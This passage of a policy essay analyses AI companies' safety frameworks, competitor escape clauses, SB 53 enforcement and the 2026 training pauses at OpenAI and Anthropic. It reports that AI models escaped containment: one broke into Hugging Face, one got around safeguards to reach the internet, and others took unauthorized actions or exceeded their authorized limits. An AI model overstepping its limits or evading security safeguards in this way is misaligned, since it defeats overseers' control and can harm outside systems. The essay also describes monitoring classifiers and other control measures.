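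If A's framework contains a clause like OpenAI's, A can invoke it without changing the framework, so the 30-day rule doesn't apply. By the day it releases the model, A must still publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A must also make any announcement the clause requires, because that requirement is part of the framework.

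The attorney general could then challenge A on each condition. A might be unable to show that it had rigorously confirmed B's lack of safeguards, or that A's own safeguards were still more protective. These disputes would be hard to resolve because people can honestly disagree about what words such as "rigorously" require. But A would have to defend its judgment with evidence, which no voluntary policy could force it to do.

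If the framework has no clause, A can add one or lower its standard for filters. It could do so on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework and its reasons four weeks later. A would still have to publish its transparency report on Tuesday, which might reveal the weaker filter before the new framework did. A could give B's release as its only justification, because the law doesn't require a good one. The attorney general could act if A published late or not at all, or if it made a misleading claim, such as saying that B had no safeguards when A had never checked. A would have a defense if the claim was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

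If A releases the model with the weaker filter without changing its framework, it has violated the framework, and B's behavior is no excuse. This is the clearest violation and the easiest to avoid, because A only has to change the text first.

SB 53 would let A conceal some of its reasoning in any of these cases, because it allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A might use them to withhold its tests of B's model. It would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

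The public reporting also has a gap, because the transparency report is due only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. If A weakened the filter on a model it had already released, it might argue that the model itself hadn't changed. A clause that required a public announcement would be especially useful then, because the law might not require one.

### How much does misuse cost?

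Supporters of these laws expect enforcement to deter companies from misusing an escape clause. Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures developers can't quietly abandon their commitments "as competition intensifies." The law's rules on published changes and false statements support this argument. So does its protection from retaliation for employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a suspected violation to the attorney general. An employee who knew that A had never tested B's model could be the best witness against A.

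The fines are a weaker deterrent. Suppose the weaker filter lets A launch a month early and earn an extra $20 million. Even if A is certain to pay the $1 million maximum for one violation, it still gains $19 million. If the state could count each of those 30 days as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $30 million, more than A earned by launching early. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. For the smallest company that the law fully covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

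California's lawmakers softened the bill as it progressed. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies also no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

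A regulator must also learn of a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, says the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois' yearly audits directly address this criticism. They should be most useful when a company has made a specific promise, because an auditor can check whether a filter passed a stated test but will struggle to find a breach of a promise to take appropriate measures.

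### A reason to promise less

The critics worry that companies will respond to these laws by writing weaker frameworks. In the two-firm example, a promise restrained company A only if breaking it brought a large enough penalty. A legal fine increases that penalty, but the state laws let A choose most of what it promises, so it can reduce its legal risk either by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them.

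Companies' separate compliance documents are the best evidence that the law may not enforce their most demanding promises. OpenAI, for example, describes its legal framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and continues to develop its broader policy separately. This separation could still benefit the public if it lets a company make ambitious voluntary promises without fearing a fine every time it falls short.

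The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found evidence of both effects. As legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. But the institute concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The laws probably helped make the frameworks longer, but many of the same weaknesses existed before any of these laws took effect, so the findings don't show that enforcement made the frameworks vaguer.

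Anthropic withdrew its pause promise less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is probably a coincidence. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law, and Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into a different document.

There is little sign so far that the laws have led companies to write more competitor clauses. OpenAI had one ready to use and left it out. Vague promises are also still easier to get around than conditional ones.

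If lawmakers keep copying what companies already do, a company that weakens its framework today may also be weakening the laws it will face later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state proposals had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A law with its own standard for acceptable risk would make it harder for companies to weaken the rules this way. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed one version, under which developers would have to show how they had reduced a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with the power to act on the results.

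## July to December 2026: pauses and delays during the race

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work in the second half of 2026, while Google kept releasing new models. These months are therefore the best test so far of each side's predictions about when developers would slow down. Defenders of escape clauses expected a developer to slow down alone only if it had a clear lead or the delay was short. Critics expected one to slow down if it had made a firm promise and the danger was clear. In February, Karnofsky predicted that no safety framework would make a frontier developer slow down much on its own.

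### OpenAI's pauses

During a test in July, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found signs that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin reported that by August 18, OpenAI had paused work on Astra and about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) meant to prepare models for release. It had also paused its largest training run, which it restarted on August 28.

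OpenAI didn't say how much the lost time set it back, but it did say that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a training run needs. The monitoring uses classifiers that check a model's activity as it works and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. With the extra 20%, a fixed supply of computers can do about 17% less training. Monitoring all of OpenAI's training this way would take the equivalent of almost nine weeks a year, far more than the pause itself, but the actual loss is smaller because the rule covers only reinforcement learning on its most capable models and Astra's use of tools.

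On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical threshold. The company explained in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI paused again that month. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so it had accepted a delay of unknown length.

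OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on November 18, says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI now wants a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. It acknowledged that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases."

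OpenAI publicly attributed these decisions to the state of its own models and safeguards. It did not make them conditional on a rival also stopping, or reserve a right to resume if a rival pulled ahead. This is some evidence against Gary Marcus's view that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. But the training pauses followed security failures that would have been hard to ignore, so they don't contradict Karnofsky's prediction. The shelved release is more informative, although OpenAI could still sell Astra in the meantime.

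### The unfinished rewrite of OpenAI's framework

When OpenAI announced the August pause, it also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It explained that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. When it rated Astra Critical in September, it still linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version. That version's competitor clause therefore seems to remain in force. OpenAI has not publicly used it, and the new version could still change its conditions.

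OpenAI has added important rules outside the framework. Its November post describes a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before outside customers can. It also describes training frontier models without live internet access. If these rules exist only in a post, OpenAI could relax them without invoking the competitor clause, which covers only the safeguards that the framework requires. The company also wrote that its judgments at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear when the group has to be involved.

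### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause at the end of August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorized actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model. Anthropic described a narrower pause, which covered its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which a model practices tasks) and external cyber evaluations.

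Anthropic doesn't seem to have estimated what it lost by pausing, or to have linked the pause to OpenAI's. But the timing made the pause less of a sacrifice, because two leading rivals had similar failures in the same summer. Each lost several weeks of some kinds of training, so neither gave the other a large advantage.

### Anthropic goes first and OpenAI matches

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a sequel that November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarized its plan:

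1. Companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what its competitors did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

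Altman's promise is a matching pledge. A common objection to such pledges is that every company may wait for another to start. This case partly answers that objection, because one company started without conditions and its main rival promised to follow within days. Embedded evaluators might also make conditional restraint easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, by exposing secret racing sooner.

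Amodei calls his theory of why rivals follow the "Race to the Top." Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and job candidates choose the company partly because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a unilateral commitment can attract staff instead of driving them away, which reduces the racing pressure that supposedly makes escape clauses necessary.

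Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but worries that job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice they don't much care about and so mislead rivals about its importance. Amodei admits that the approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

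### Following through on the pledges

Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. The company documents and news reports discussed here don't describe OpenAI doing the same. OpenAI's November post describes oversight by its own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This oversight is useful, but it isn't what Altman promised to match. Less than three months had passed since he made the pledge, so it's too early to call the pledge broken.

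Anthropic had also given METR unusual access for a different project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's staff reviewed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The assessment isn't evidence that Anthropic kept the pledge, though it shows what such access can achieve.

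METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster.

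That reason may well be sincere and might be right, but it means competition limits what outsiders learn, even at a company that has invited them in. A developer that justified weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival could redact the supporting evidence on similar grounds.

### The White House accord and shared thresholds

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. The similarity depends on how the companies carry out the accord, because an auditor might only visit, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company.

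The accord's main advantage over a single company's promise is that the largest American competitors accepted it together, so none of them has to fear being the only one to pay for an auditor. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignores it risks only its reputation. It also doesn't cover Chinese developers, some of which signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

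In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared capability thresholds. Each developer now sets its own thresholds and runs its own tests, so two companies can rate the same model differently. Shared thresholds and tests would make claims about a rival easier to check, which would help OpenAI apply its own competitor clause. But they wouldn't oblige anyone to stop unless the companies also agreed on the safeguards each threshold requires and the consequences for a company that goes ahead without them.

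Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, moved a little in that direction in an essay on November 30. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These proposals were for the industry to act together, and OpenAI had not said it would keep to such limits if others refused.

### Anthropic delays its next model

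The same day, in the sequel to his September essay, Amodei announced the clearest act of restraint by a frontier developer so far. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the main steps:

- Anthropic pushed back pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.
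- It halted the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse. Some launches had slipped as a result.
- For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models.
- It is moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research. It had already moved dozens of technical staff in the preceding months.

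Anthropic delayed training to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and delayed full internal use of a frontier model. It was also building restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

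Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. This distinguishes it from the summer pauses. Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next models than it had at the time, and it delayed training to reach that standard. It did not ask any competitor to delay first, and the length of the delay depends on Anthropic's own progress, not on what competitors do.

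The announcement still did not promise a stop, and smaller-scale research continued inside the company. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he believed that AI would bring great benefits and could be safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be safe. That commitment has no exception for competitors, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

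### How much the delay costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by two months, stopping completely for six weeks would use up about 70% of that lead.

The delay looks smaller when compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. If the company is now progressing twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates for some tasks, it could stop work for six weeks and still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

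The 14-day wait delays research even less. Safety work can use the new model during it, and researchers can keep using the previous model to improve capabilities. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a developer that waits 14 days loses the equivalent of 2.8 days of research at the old pace, compared with 18 days for a 90-day wait.

Amodei thinks the law should require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, about a sixth to a quarter of that, and the gap is a rough measure of how much competition matters to the company. Reuters attributed the gap to investors' pressure to keep up in the race. Amodei called the shorter period an experiment and said it might grow.

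Google, meanwhile, kept going. It had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect at least one rival to use the six weeks to catch up or pull ahead.

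Investors didn't seem to punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had gone public 11 days earlier, in the largest initial public offering on record. Share prices move for many reasons, and one day's trading can't show whether Anthropic will lose customers or influence because of the delay.

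The pause could also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they have only Amodei's word for the original November date. Another commenter replied that using such a public statement to cover for racing would be egregious, and that somebody inside would probably expose it. A false claim might also breach California's law against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Embedded evaluators could settle this by comparing the company's earlier training plans with its use of computing since November.

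### Whether any framework required these steps

The frameworks fit some of the pauses better than others. The table gives the closest rule for each one.

| Pause | Stated reason | Length | Closest rule in the company's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August training | Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra was Critical | About two weeks for some training; until August 28 for the largest run | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them, for a Critical model |
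| OpenAI, September training | A model reached the internet without permission | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | The same rule, if the models were Critical |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | No date given | No release until OpenAI has sufficiently minimized the risks |
| Anthropic, summer training | Two incidents | Several weeks | None that clearly required a pause |
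| Anthropic, pretraining | A higher standard for the next models | At least six weeks | The lead condition, if Anthropic had a clear lead |
| Anthropic, general releases | Classifiers not good enough at detecting misuse | Until they improve | Specific protections against weapons misuse, but no general halt |

OpenAI's pause of its work on Astra comes closest to a framework working as its designers intended. The company found that a model might cross a threshold, paused, prepared stronger safeguards and then released the model. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. But OpenAI didn't confirm the rating until September 1, after it had restarted its largest run, so it paused before the framework clearly required it to. The Hugging Face breach would probably have led to some kind of pause even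 without a framework. If the framework did contribute, the episode is an exception to Karnofsky's prediction, though a small one because the delay was short.

Anthropic's case is more complicated because of a disclosure it made three weeks before Amodei's essay. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10, in a document for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

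Crossing that threshold triggers Anthropic's unilateral plans for automated research, which Williams and Freund describe as a duty to pursue the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. A delay that gives staff more time for security and alignment fits these plans well, but none of the plans requires a delay.

The lead condition might apply. Anthropic's November statement suggests that it may be close to having the kind of model the condition covers. But the company would also need clear evidence of a lead, which is hard to claim given Amodei's own description of the race and Google's announcement about self-improvement.

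People can disagree about how many months make a lead "significant". A commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario, assumed that a two-month lead would oblige Anthropic to delay until it had contained the risk or used up its lead. On that reading, the November delay might have been required. Anthropic did not present it that way, and Amodei described a recent decision to hold the company to a higher standard. Unless Anthropic says otherwise in its next reports, its framework most likely allowed the delay without requiring it.

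This makes the November delay a poor test of Karnofsky's prediction, which was about what a framework can make a company do. No commitment seems to have forced Anthropic to delay, so the delay doesn't contradict him. Yet Anthropic acted much as it had promised to before it withdrew that promise in February. It judged that its protections weren't good enough for the next model and put off training until they were.

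### What the delay says about promises

Critics of escape clauses can reasonably argue that one company could have held back on its own all along. Anthropic slowed down while Google released new models, before any law required it to, and less than two weeks after going public. Its leaders had argued for years that stopping alone would let careless developers win the race. If Anthropic could delay for six weeks in the middle of that race, it should also be able to firmly promise delays on this scale, and it could have done so in February instead of leaving the matter to its judgment.

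Defenders would answer that Anthropic could act this way because its policy was flexible. A rule that required proof of danger would not have called for a delay, since the company had no proof that its next model would be dangerous and no incident to respond to. The old promise might have demanded a pause of years, whereas Anthropic has now chosen a standard it hopes to reach in weeks. A company may be more willing to pause if it can decide for how long.

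That flexibility also makes the delay hard to judge. Anthropic has promised to extend it if progress is unsatisfactory, but hasn't published a test for whether progress is good enough. In January it could declare itself satisfied with modest improvements, and no outsider could say it had broken its promise. A short, fixed requirement, such as completing a particular security project before training begins, would have been practical and checkable.

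Other readers think the delay proves little about restraint that requires real sacrifice. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's general position with a hypothetical in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else gets there first. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, so it would be a mistake even for a company that took the 20% chance of disaster very seriously. This argument only counts against a pause long enough to change who gets there first, so it is consistent with both Anthropic's short delay and its refusal to promise more.

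He also observed that OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount that autumn because of its safety problems. If so, Anthropic's delay left it in roughly the same position against OpenAI, its closest American rival, but not against Google. He suspected that American companies worried less about Chinese competitors than before, partly because they had made it harder for rivals to train models on their models' answers. Under those conditions, Anthropic gave up less by delaying than it would have a year earlier.

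The defenders' original prediction allowed for a short delay like this one, while the critics' depended on a firm promise, which Anthropic had withdrawn. The defenders did somewhat better on that question. But Anthropic also did more than people had reason to expect from a policy that guaranteed so little, and it didn't wait for proof that its rivals were careful. If Anthropic extended the delay in January while Google's models improved, that would be much stronger evidence that a company can hold back when doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

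### From voluntary delays to a speed limit

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. His essay proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that crossed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In most cases, states could set stricter rules, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

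A law of this kind would remove the main reason for a competitor clause among American companies. OpenAI and Google would have to wait as long as Anthropic before using a new model to build its successor, so none would lose ground to the others.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, criticized the proposal, complaining that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also thought that rules for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. This second objection is weaker if the rules apply only to the few companies that train frontier models, but those companies would still have a strong interest in which companies the law covers.

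Foreign competitors are the harder problem because an American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold them back, including tighter controls on chips, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz criticizes much else in the essay but agrees with him on this.

In effect, Amodei is proposing a lead condition for a whole country, which can slow down because it is ahead. How long it stays ahead depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a 90-day wait sets the country back 18 days per generation of models, as in the earlier example, a six-month lead over a rival that didn't wait would last about ten generations. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set the country back 90 days, and the lead would be gone after two generations.
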